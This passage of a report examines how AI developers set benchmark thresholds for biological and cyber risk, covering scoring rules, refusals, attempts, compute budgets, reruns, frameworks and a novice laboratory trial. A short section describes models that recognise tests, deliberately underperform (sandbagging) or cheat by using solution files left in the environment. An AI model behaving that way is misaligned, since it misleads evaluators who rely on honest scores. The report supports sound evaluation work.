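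METR asks for ceilings significantly below expert level. If the threshold were three quarters of the expert scores, six of the 18 models would cross it, including DeepSeek-R1. That model came within about two points of the experts on ProtocolQA but got barely half their score on BioLP-bench, so its average is almost ten points below a threshold set at full expert level.

So the characteristic error of averaging is to miss a model with one dangerous strength. An any-test rule makes the opposite error, and makes it more often as a developer adds tests. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless model through bad luck. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

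1 − 0.95^m

where m is the number of tests. That is about 10% with two tests, 19% with four and 40% with ten. Real hazard benchmarks overlap, so the true figures are lower, but the direction is the same. A developer can compensate by moving each ceiling further up, at the price of missing more models that are strong on only one test.

Averaging works better here because random errors on the tests partly cancel out. For o4-mini, the standard error is about 4.6 points on ProtocolQA alone (again assuming 108 questions) and about 2.5 points for the average of the two protocol tests.

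An any-test rule also avoids the problem of how to scale scores from different tests. Averaging treats a point on BioLP-bench and a point on ProtocolQA as equal, although experts score twice as high on ProtocolQA. If we instead divide each of o4-mini's accuracies by the expert score on that test, it reaches 117% of expert level on BioLP-bench and 82% on ProtocolQA, for an average of 99.7%. That puts o4-mini almost at the threshold, while the lab's scale puts it nearly 4 points away. Neither scale is obviously right, and a developer that sets a separate ceiling for each test doesn't have to choose between them.

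The choice of rule also depends on the consequences of a mistake. Under METR's template, a false alarm means the developer has to run a thorough evaluation, but it doesn't necessarily stop a release. A company can tolerate quite a few false alarms of that kind, so an any-test rule suits a first screening. It is less suitable for a threshold that halts development, because one leaked or badly marked test could stop work on a harmless model.

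### When a composite is defensible

Averaging makes the most sense when several tests measure the same ability and differ mainly in their flaws. BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA nearly fit this description, since both test laboratory troubleshooting and differ mainly in the form of the answer. Their average is arguably more trustworthy than either score alone. The argument would be stronger if models always ranked similarly on both, but DeepSeek-R1 does not.

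When the tests measure different abilities, the right rule depends on how an attacker would use those abilities. If any one of them is enough for an attack, the threshold should count as crossed when the model crosses it on any test. If the attacker needs all of them from the model, the weakest one limits the danger, and it would be more accurate to require the model to cross on every test. Averaging the scores fits neither case because it lets strong and weak results offset each other.

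The lab sets a separate yellow line for each of its two hacking tests instead of averaging them. The line is a safety score of 60 on Cybench, which covers help given to a human attacker, and 50 on the lab's own PACEbench, which covers attacks that a model carries out alone. Crossing either line is enough for a warning, but no model did.

PACEbench is itself a composite, with deliberately unequal weights. Single flaws make up 30% of the score, networks with several machines 20%, a complete chain of attacks 20%, and defended systems 30%. The best model scored 41.7%, and no model completed the chain. Since the other parts add up to 80%, a model could cross the 50% threshold without completing the chain.

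Refusal rates give the clearest reason to keep scores separate. The lab calls 80% the "minimum" refusal rate on each of the two biological tests, but a model can miss that minimum and still get a good average. Llama-3.1-8b refused only 74% of the SOSBench requests and still had the best overall biology score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet met both minimums, with 89.9% and 95.6%, but crossed the threshold because it showed more knowledge.

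Separate thresholds would have given more sensible results for these models. All 18 beat the experts on WMDP-Bio, so a simple knowledge threshold would have required adequate safeguards for all of them. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet refused at least 80% of prompts on both tests, and only one of those two passed under the composite threshold.

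## Running the tests so that scores are comparable

Comparing a new score with a threshold or a reference score is of little use unless the tester ran the test in roughly the same way. The tester has to choose a version of the model, write prompts, supply tools, limit attempts and computation, and decide how to handle refusals. Any of these choices can change a score by more than two tasks, which is the gap between xAI's example threshold on Cybench and its reference score.

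*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for independent testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It advises testers to always mark answers in the same way. It says that whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly with another.

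### The version of the model

xAI's and Shanghai AI Lab's thresholds ran into trouble by using one score to measure knowledge and refusals together. Testers can avoid this by matching the version of the model to the purpose of the threshold.

| Version tested | Meaning of a low score | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded | Plain requests get little help, but the model may have the knowledge | The model has the knowledge and its safeguards do not withhold it |
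| Without refusals | The model probably lacks the ability, if the testers tried hard | The model has the ability, but the safeguards remain untested |

The Frontier Model Forum says companies may keep "low-refusal" models purely for testing, sometimes with extra fine-tuning on the abilities of concern. Ordinary safety training hides abilities that even an attacker with few resources could reach through basic fine-tuning or a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals).

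Removing the refusals can lower a model's scores, though. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite two tests in which an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them. They suspect that fine-tuning a model to comply makes it less capable, so they recommend testing both versions. For a rule-out threshold, it makes sense to count the higher score.

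Later fine-tuning can also restore an ability that the developer suppressed. This matters most for models with open weights, because anyone can fine-tune them and nobody can recall the copies.

The tested version may also be older than the released one. Some companies are exploring ways to test a snapshot, a copy of the model saved during training, and then check with automated measurements that later changes have not made the model much more capable. The Forum says these methods are not yet reliable. A Future of Life Institute comparison lists the final biology tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 as using the released versions.

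### Counting refusals

Suppose a model gets 49 of 100 questions right and 21 wrong, and refuses the other 30. Its score is 49% if refusals count as wrong answers. If the tester leaves refusals out, the score is 49 out of 70, or 70%. With a rule-out threshold of 60%, the company could clear or flag the model on the same answers, depending on how refusals are counted.

Neither figure measures what the model would score if it never refused. Counting refusals as errors assumes that the model knew none of the answers it withheld, while leaving them out assumes that it knew those answers as often as the rest. But the questions it refuses are probably the more hazardous ones, which may be harder or easier than average. We can conclude only that the unrestricted score lies between 49% and 79%, so the company has not ruled anything out.

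McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose how far refusals affected a result, for example by giving the number of questions refused, from which a reader can work out the range. But some refusals are hard to spot because a model may give a vague or incomplete answer instead of declining. Searching for stock refusal phrases would miss these, so somebody has to read a sample of the answers.

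### Prompts, tools and tuning

To rule out an ability, a tester needs to know how much elicitation is enough. The Forum bases the answer on what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve with their money and skill. Under METR's template for trailing developers, once a model crosses the early thresholds, testers can rule out an ability only if the model still fails after the kind of effort that an attacker with its full weights and code might make. That effort could include fine-tuning the model to attempt harmful tasks or having several copies work together.

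Much of elicitation is routine work, such as trying several scaffolds, rewording unclear instructions and reading transcripts for trivial failures. For example, a model might find the flag in a Cybench task but score 0 because it submitted the flag with a stray quotation mark.

This effort can conflict with fair comparison. The Forum recommends using prompting techniques consistently across the models in a relative capability assessment, but techniques that worked for an older reference model may understate a newer model's ability. A company can get around this by testing its model twice, once under the reference model's conditions to compare it with the reference score, and once with the best available prompts and tools to judge whether it has the ability at all.

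Testers can also tune prompts too closely to the test by using the same questions for tuning and for the final score. The International Network describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the set and keeping 20–30% for the reported result.

This advice fits large question sets much better than Cybench. Keeping 20–30% of its 40 tasks leaves only 8 to 12 for the final run. At a score of 30% on ten tasks, the standard error is over 14 points, twice that of the full set, and a threshold set for all 40 tasks no longer applies. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and with a benchmark this small, a tester would do better to tune on hacking exercises from elsewhere and save all 40 tasks for the final run.

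### One attempt or ten

If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving the task at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

As in the earlier example, ten attempts turn a 10% chance of success into a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A company whose model scores 10% with one attempt per task therefore cannot claim that the model is far below a reference model that scored 35% with ten attempts.

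There is also no way to convert an average pass@1 score into a pass@10 score, because the result depends on how the successes are spread across the tasks. These three invented models all score 10% on a 40-task test with one attempt:

| Model | Ability | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always solves 4 tasks and never solves the others | 10% | 10% |
| B | Has a 10% chance on every task | 10% | 65% |
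| C | Always solves 2 tasks, has a 10% chance on 20 and never solves the others | 10% | 38% |

Only Model A falls below a pass@10 reference score of 35%. The company has to make the ten attempts to find out which kind of model it has. It can then calculate both pass@1 and pass@10 from the same records, since pass@1 is the average share of attempts that succeed.

Ten attempts per task is a convention, and an attacker can make more. A model that solves a task 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred.

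A single attempt may also contain many guesses. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers in one run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the software reported whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it confirmed only that the answer was saved. Hackers find out whether an attempt succeeded as they work, but in biology a user would have to carry out the experiment. A biology troubleshooting test that gives the model feedback on whether it is right would therefore overstate the help a novice could get.

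### Computation budgets

Testers usually cap the number of tokens (word fragments) that a model can read and write, or the number of turns it can take. These limits reduced accuracy only slightly when models tended to get stuck early, but recent models can make good use of far more computation.

The UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests that the institute and Irregular, a security company, ran with up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns per attempt. Recent models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by a roughly constant number of percentage points.

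AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of the tokens adds the same amount to the score, 5.4 points, the model would score about 17% with 10 million tokens and pass 20% at roughly 14 million. A company with a 20% threshold could therefore clear or flag this model depending on the token limit it chose.

Models can also complete longer tasks when they have a larger token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of hacking tasks by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models, this length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert around 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million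 tokens.

Newer models also gain more from extra computation than older ones. Testing a new model under the same small computation cap as an earlier reference model therefore hides part of the improvement, and is likely to hide more with each generation.

Extra computation doesn't help equally on every test. McFadyen and colleagues compared typical published budgets with much larger ones:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Increase in token budget | Average gain (points) |
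|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical answers | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the budgets started large and increased only a little. AISI found a gain of about 25% on those tests when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Extra computation more clearly stops helping on HealthBench, where a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference.

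None of these benchmarks covers laboratory troubleshooting. AISI expects computation to help most where a model can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit, so scores on ProtocolQA and the VCT may rise less than scores on Cybench. But scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose 8.3 points even without feedback, so a company should measure the effect on its biology tests rather than assume there is none.

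Cost does little to justify a low token limit on hacking tests. AISI's runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average, and none reached $60. At the average price, ten attempts at each of Cybench's 40 tasks would cost about $4,000. A modestly funded attacker could also afford runs like these.

A low cap is still useful for tracking how quickly models improve. AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens for this purpose, because without it models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the length of task they can handle. AISI accepts that the cap understates their ability, which is acceptable for a trend line but not for a rule-out threshold.

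The tester can judge whether a token budget is large enough by plotting the score against the number of tokens used. If the score is still rising at the cap, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on AISI's hacking exercises, and the scores of all ten were still rising at 50 million tokens. Under METR's template, the company repeats its full evaluation at least every six months because elicitation keeps improving after release.

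### When outsiders rerun a test

The most direct way to check a developer's score is for outsiders to rerun the test, but they may lack access to the private model, scaffold or questions the developer used. In the clearest public example of a rerun giving different scores, OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the VCT. When SecureBio later tested them, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

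*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) traces the discrepancy mainly to the answer format. OpenAI had the models choose one correct option, while SecureBio used its stricter multiple-response format. OpenAI also used an early version of the benchmark with slightly different questions. Neither organisation necessarily made a mistake, and SecureBio did not publish its recommended method until after OpenAI's report.

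The test format affected how the models compared as well as their individual scores. OpenAI's results suggested that o3 was no better at virology than o1, perhaps because both had reached the ceiling of the easier format. In the harder format, SecureBio found that o3 scored nine points higher. A company that relied on the easier format for a relative capability assessment would have concluded that o3 added no risk beyond o1's. It could not have corrected the scores afterwards by subtracting a fixed amount, because the change in method lowered o1's score by 24 points and o3's by only 15.

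The rerun may also explain one of xAI's reference scores. xAI's draft gives 35.4% as the best VCT result as of January 2025 without naming the model. A likely source is SecureBio's 35% for o1, which OpenAI had released the month before. Comparing OpenAI's 59% with that reference score, or with the virologists' 22.1%, would mix two formats.

Two testers can also get different scores because they are not using quite the same model. Companies that host a model may compress it to save money or limit how much text it can take in, and a tester who runs an open model may configure it badly. The International Network therefore advises testers to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This catches broken set-ups, but it also means that outsiders look hardest for errors when their scores differ from the developer's, and may miss a mistake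 that both have made.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when something in a prompt suggests that it is being tested, and it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Either could make a low score misleading. Evaluators search transcripts for remarks that show awareness of a test. They often use another language model for this search and compare a sample of its findings with human judgements. They also look for odd patterns, such as failing easy questions but answering similar ones correctly. These checks are imperfect because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

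The same transcripts can reveal cheating, which raises scores. Blocking internet access stops a model from looking up answers, but not from using solution files left in the test environment, so testers still need to read the transcripts.

### What an outsider needs to know

Developers' reports leave out much of this information. Reed and colleagues compared the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any one benchmark, even counting those it met only in part. The o3 report's highest count was 11 of 20, for ProtocolQA. None of the three companies gave full details of its elicitation or specified what result would have disproved its conclusion about the model's abilities.

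If a company doesn't report the prompts, tools and other elicitation it used in a test, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the model crossed a benchmark threshold. When the threshold is described in words instead, the same omission makes the company's judgement hard to assess. The Future of Life Institute's summary of Grok 4's biology tests lists the benchmarks and the use of quantitative metrics, but includes none of these details.

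ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government, begins with the purpose of the evaluation and the setting it is meant to inform. An outsider checking a benchmark threshold also needs:

- the exact version of the model, its active safeguards, and any differences from the released version
- the version of the benchmark, the number of questions, and the reason for choosing any subset
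- the answer format and marking method, including how well an automated marker agreed with people
- the prompts, tools, scaffold and reasoning settings, and the data the company used to tune them
- the number of attempts, the rule for combining them, any feedback between answers, and the limits on tokens, turns and time
- the number of refusals, and any signs of cheating or test awareness
- the score with its margin of error, and results at several budgets if it was still rising
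- the reference score and the conditions behind it
- the threshold itself, the result that counts as crossing it, and the date on which the company fixed both

Some of these details could help an attacker, particularly the methods that got past a model's safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company withhold them from the public report but share them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body about what it saw.

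## Turning a score into a deployment decision

Once a developer has a score it trusts, it has to decide whether to release the model, restrict it, test it further or stop training. Some companies tie the decision to the score in advance, while others treat the score as one piece of evidence and leave the decision to senior staff. Most also leave themselves some way to depart from their commitments.

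### What a crossed threshold sets off

In METR's template for trailing developers, a model that crosses a benchmark threshold starts this process:

1. The responsible team tells the chief executive, the outside auditor and the rest of the company, and stricter rules take effect immediately.
2. Evaluators look for tasks that the dangerous ability would require, and try hard to get the model to do them.
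3. They write a report on what the model cannot do and how much further training would be safe. An internal committee and an outside organisation review it and decide which abilities they can rule out.
4. For any ability they cannot rule out, the company adds the matching protections, or stops developing and deploying the model until it has them.
5. If the company cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluation that its security matches the model's abilities, it halts frontier development until it can.

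The fourth step reverses the burden of proof. While the model scores below every threshold, the company may assume that it is safe. Once the model reaches any threshold, the company has to treat it as dangerous unless there is reasonably strong evidence that it is not. This rule doesn't require proof of danger, which benchmarks are bad at providing.

The required protections depend on the danger. If a model can help with chemical or biological weapons, the company must be able to stop most cybercriminal groups from stealing it, and its safeguards must keep the model from meaningfully helping malicious users. The requirement for hacking is looser. The company studies whether the model could have catastrophic effects out of proportion to its value for defence, and if so, it only has to "consider" further requirements. METR warns that these later measures may be inadequate for companies building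 the most advanced models.

Shanghai AI Lab assigns each model to one of three zones. A developer can release a green model routinely, with continuous monitoring. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. For a red model, the developer suspends development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk. The lab defines danger as a combination of who might misuse the model, where it is deployed and what it can do. A capability score helps assess only the last of these. None of the models in the lab's July 2025 tests crossed a red line. Other companies had already released many of them, such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, so a yellow rating had no automatic effect.

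### Restricting who gets the model

A company can also respond to a high score by giving only some users access to a model's full abilities. xAI's 2025 draft allowed this. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy based mainly on the European Code of Practice, describes one way to do it. The company verifies the identity of customers who want advanced help with biology or hacking, and sends such requests from everyone else to a weaker model. For biology, it also monitors use, filters the model's inputs and outputs, and checks that no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that reliably defeats the safeguards, has turned up in thousands of hours of attempts. It does not release the weights.

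Anterola and colleagues add access to their model of expected harm with a multiplier:

E[H under release condition r] = s × E[H]

where E[H] is the expected yearly harm if the developer offers the model through a public interface, and s is 1 for that kind of release. Vetting users brings s below 1. Publishing the weights can push it above 1, because people can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its protections.

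Suppose a company tolerates $1 billion of additional expected harm a year, and releasing its model through a public interface would add $2 billion. These figures and the multipliers below are invented.

| Form of release | Multiplier | Expected yearly harm | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users only | 0.3 | $0.6 billion | Yes |
| Public interface | 1 | $2 billion | No |
| Downloadable weights | 4 | $8 billion | No |

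The model has the same benchmark scores in all three rows. A company that sets one threshold for every kind of release will therefore be too strict with vetted users or too lenient with downloadable weights. Putting real numbers in the table is much harder. Anterola and colleagues describe their own multipliers as illustrative, and say that the effect of release conditions has the weakest evidence of any part of their model. They intend the calculation to help companies set thresholds, not to decide a release by itself.

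### Releasing a model despite its score

xAI's exception for models whose expected benefits outweigh the risk shown on one benchmark is probably easiest to defend in the draft's own example, cyber defence. The skill that finds a flaw for an attacker also finds it for the software's owner, who can repair it.

However, a Cybench score cannot show whether attackers or defenders would gain more from the model. That depends on how many defenders use it, how quickly they install patches, and how many attackers were previously held back by a lack of skill. The company would have to estimate all of this even though it stands to profit from the release. Giving the model to verified security teams first would solve part of the problem, since they could fix some flaws before attackers got access.

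Other companies' frameworks allow exceptions based on what competitors do. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. It promised that if it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. Stelling and colleagues found a comparable clause in OpenAI's framework, and Google DeepMind added one in version 3.0 of its framework.

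Such clauses let one careless company lower the standard for everyone. But a company that keeps to a strict threshold while its rivals ignore theirs may lose customers without making the public much safer. Stelling and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum has raised this concern about fixed thresholds. To predict a decision under such a clause, an outsider must know how the company judges its competitors, as well as the model's score and the threshold.

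### Scores as evidence for a worded threshold

Companies that define their thresholds in words run many of the same tests, but combine the results with other evidence. According to METR, Anthropic ran trials of whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, measured how well it could automate work involved in acquiring pathogens, and tested it on LAB-Bench, a public benchmark. The novice trials were closer to the wording of the threshold than LAB-Bench was.

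Anthropic's 2025 testing also used numbers within this broader judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists rule-in and rule-out thresholds among the company's methods, along with human and model baselines. A rule-in threshold is a score above which the company has evidence that the model has the ability. If, for example, the rule-out threshold were 40% and the rule-in threshold were 75%, a model that scored 60% would be in between, and the company would have to rely on other tests. Two thresholds avoid treating 39% and 41% as opposite findings, but they leave the company without a fixed rule for scores in the gap.

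Anthropic had different tests for its next level of biological risk, at which a model could substantially accelerate advanced or state-scale research. These included a creative biology test from SecureBio and short computational tasks from Faculty, an AI company. A model could pass the tests about helping novices but fail these, in which case Anthropic would add the protections required at the lower level but not those required at the next.

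For automated AI research, Anthropic's version 2.2 named a prerequisite in advance. If a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, the company would conclude that the model could not fully automate a junior researcher's work. Stelling and colleagues object that Anthropic never justified the choice of two to eight hours. Still, an outsider could check this condition much more easily than the threshold it supports, which is described in words.

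In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. If a model reached the company's early-warning thresholds, the company would draw up a response plan based on the results and how it intended to deploy the model.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of Google's critical capability levels for weapons, hacking or AI research. But the model reached the alert threshold for the first level of help with cyberattacks, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. Such an alert is useful even if the test is a rough proxy, because a false alarm leads only to some extra work.

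OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches "High", the lower of its two levels. At "Critical", it also requires them during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. It treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry. Staff put the test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that assesses the risk and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and can do so without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

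At Amazon, the testing team reports any result beyond a critical capability threshold to the senior vice-president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. The development team then applies "appropriate safeguards", and Amazon tests the model again with them in place. The second test shows whether the safeguards reduce the help a user gets, but it cannot show whether the reduction is large enough, because Amazon has not said in advance what would be appropriate.

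G42 has four levels of safeguards against misuse, in ascending order: basic protections, monitoring and prompt filtering, phased release with adversarial testing, and maximum protection. It has four matching levels of security, the lowest of which can allow an open-source release. Its public summary gives no scores that would move a model from one level to the next. G42 says it will add safeguards, change the system's behaviour or limit deployment if a model approaches a capability threshold. This gives the company more time than waiting until a model crosses the threshold, but without a number, "approaches" is open to interpretation.

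### A safeguard level for every risk level

Stelling and colleagues want companies to fix their paired thresholds for risk and safeguards in advance. They call the measure of risk a key risk indicator and the measure of protection a key control indicator. A company might promise that if its model, with refusals removed, scores above 50% on a troubleshooting test, fewer than 1% of attempts to defeat its safeguards will succeed before it releases the model. (The 1% figure is one of their examples of a measurable safeguard, and the 50% is invented.)

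The required protection can guard against theft of the model, misuse by customers, or the model acting against its developer's wishes. The company should also explain why the protection would keep the remaining risk below the level it tolerates, and commit to stopping if it cannot meet the requirement. The explanation is the difficult part because it requires estimating risk from measurements. A company can measure that its model scores 50% on a benchmark and that 1% of attacks succeed, but it needs a risk analysis to show that a 1% success rate is low enough for a model with that score, when 0.1% might be needed.

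SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and her co-authors worked, assessed how close companies come to this. It scored the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of its 65 criteria and gave the four areas in the table below equal weight. The graders read only the frameworks, so a company with good but undocumented practices would score badly. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how well it was designed, and marked down phrases such as "may consider".

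The median company scored 18%. A framework that copied the best practice from each of the twelve would have reached 51%.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | xAI | Magic | Median of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 17% | 22% | 12% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% | 18% | 21% | 14% | 17% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 24% | 5% | 8% | 21% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 16% | 10% | 20% |
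| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 16% | 11% | 18% |

xAI and Magic, the two companies that rely most on benchmarks, both came out below the median. xAI was better than most at analysing risks but had the lowest score of all for treating them, partly because it gave no details of how it would protect its models from theft. The graders used its August 2025 framework, which no longer contained the February draft's example scores. G42 came third, although SaferAI had helped to write its framework.

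It would be a mistake to read these results as a verdict on benchmark thresholds, because the grading gives numbers very little weight. Numerical risk thresholds account for 45% of the marks for risk indicators. Those make up 30% of a category worth 65% of the analysis score, which is a quarter of the total:

0.45 × 0.30 × 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.022

A company with a perfect numerical threshold for every risk would gain about 2.2 points out of 100. xAI and Magic have low totals mostly because they specified little about safeguards and decision-making.

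No company received more than 10% for measurable thresholds on safeguards against misuse. That seems harsh on xAI, whose August framework includes a ceiling on answers to restricted queries. The graders may have given it little credit because xAI says only that it "may utilize" its thresholds. Nine of the twelve companies also scored 10% or less for justifying their pairs. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50%, for explaining why certain abilities call for stronger security.

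The graders also looked for a promise to stop development if safeguards fell short. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50% each, although xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system in some circumstances. Anthropic later removed its commitments to pause unilaterally in version 3.0 of its policy. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with publishing extensive reasons for the change.

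### Fixed triggers and judgement

The case for a fixed trigger is that companies make deployment decisions under commercial pressure. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic relaxed its requirements for protecting models from theft before releasing its first model under the stricter standard. The change may have been a reasonable correction, but they argue that Anthropic should first have shown where its earlier view of the risk was wrong. When a company publishes a new rule shortly before it needs it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is correcting a mistake or giving in to pressure.

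A number also makes a broken promise easier to prove. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator could check fairly easily whether a company released a model that scored 62% after promising to stop at 60%, but it would be much harder to prove that a company misjudged "meaningful assistance". The threat of fines also gives companies a reason to avoid numbers and to write "may" instead of "will".

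Fixed triggers are weaker where nobody can connect the score to the harm. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biology, they found too little evidence to derive a numerical minimum standard. A developer can still choose a number for a biology test, but it would be committing to a guess. If the guess is too low, harmless models will keep crossing the threshold and staff will learn to treat a crossing as a formality. A company that relies on judgement instead can give more weight to a well-run trial with novices than to a quiz whose answers have leaked.

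How accurately a benchmark must predict danger depends on the response it triggers. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of harm, that further testing costs $2 million, and that a halt costs $500 million. If either response would prevent the harm, testing is worth its cost when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.02%, and a halt is worth its cost when that chance exceeds 5%. A mediocre benchmark can therefore justify a fixed trigger for more tests even if it can't justify one for a halt.

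The two sides of this dispute are also closer than they look, because whether a threshold is stated in numbers or words does not determine how strictly a company must respond when a model crosses it. xAI's draft set numerical thresholds but allowed the company to release a model that exceeded them if it judged the benefits large enough. Anthropic's version 2.2 defined its thresholds in words, but once a model required the stricter security standard, the company had to pause training of equally capable models until it met that standard.

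Under METR's 2025 sample policy, a company presumes that a model has reached a dangerous level in biology if its scores on biology benchmarks are similar to those of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The policy notes that the developers of these three models all added protections as a precaution, because they thought their models might have reached that level. The company can overturn the presumption with better evidence, such as a laboratory trial showing that the model gives novices little help.

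This puts the burden of proof on the company without treating the benchmark as conclusive. However, the developers of the three reference models had not shown that those models were dangerous either. The presumption therefore extends one precautionary decision to other companies, and it could be far too strict if later trials show that the reference models gave little uplift.

### Warning levels between biological thresholds

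Even a company that judges evidence honestly may be slow to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold defined by a complete weapon. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model had reached its threshold for helping with known chemical or biological weapons, but not the one for novel weapons. It still added protective measures for both.

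A proposal published the same month argues that thresholds of this kind are biased towards a finding of "not crossed". A company can justify that finding by pointing to one missing or uncertain step in a weapons project. Showing that a model has crossed the threshold requires evidence that it comes close to enabling the whole project, which nobody can ethically test from start to finish. After a finding of "not crossed", the company may still add protections, as Anthropic did, but no earlier commitment obliges it to.

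The proposal would keep the highest thresholds and add warning levels below them. Each warning level would track a particular bottleneck, such as how long novices take to finish a task with the model's help or how often an expert has to correct the model. The company would decide in advance how large a change triggers stronger protection, and would have to justify any decision not to escalate.

Suppose novices take 40 hours to complete a harmless laboratory task with ordinary tools and 26 hours with a new model, a 35% reduction. If the company had set a warning level at 25%, it would now have to verify the identity of users who ask for advanced biology help, even if the model still fails at other steps needed to make a weapon.

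The proposal doesn't specify levels, and choosing them would raise the same difficulties as choosing a benchmark threshold. A 35% saving on an easy task may matter less than a 5% saving on the step that stops most attackers. Trials with volunteers also cost far more than benchmarks, and may take longer than a company is willing to delay a release. A practical version would probably use benchmark scores to decide which models need a trial, and trial results to decide which protections those models need.

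## Checking whether a score predicts real-world harm

A benchmark threshold can misclassify a model in two ways. A false clearance occurs when a model scores on the safe side of the threshold but would help someone cause severe harm. A false alarm occurs when a developer restricts or halts a model that crossed the threshold but would have done little damage.

Measuring how often each error occurs would require a record of models, their scores and the harm each one later caused. No such record exists for catastrophes, so researchers use substitutes, mainly experiments with volunteers in biology and simulated attacks in cybersecurity. Most of this work has tested the strongest models available at the time, so it can show that a high-scoring model is less dangerous than its score suggests, but rarely that a low-scoring model is more dangerous.

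### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An uplift trial gives a model to some participants but not others and compares what the two groups achieve. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulate a procedure for making a virus.

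All 153 participants could use the internet. Of these, 77 chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, while the other 76 had no access to language models. Nobody received a protocol or a list of materials, so participants had to work out what to do and what to ask for. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

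The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of those rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

Most of the secondary results favored the group with models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled the tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that access to a language model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

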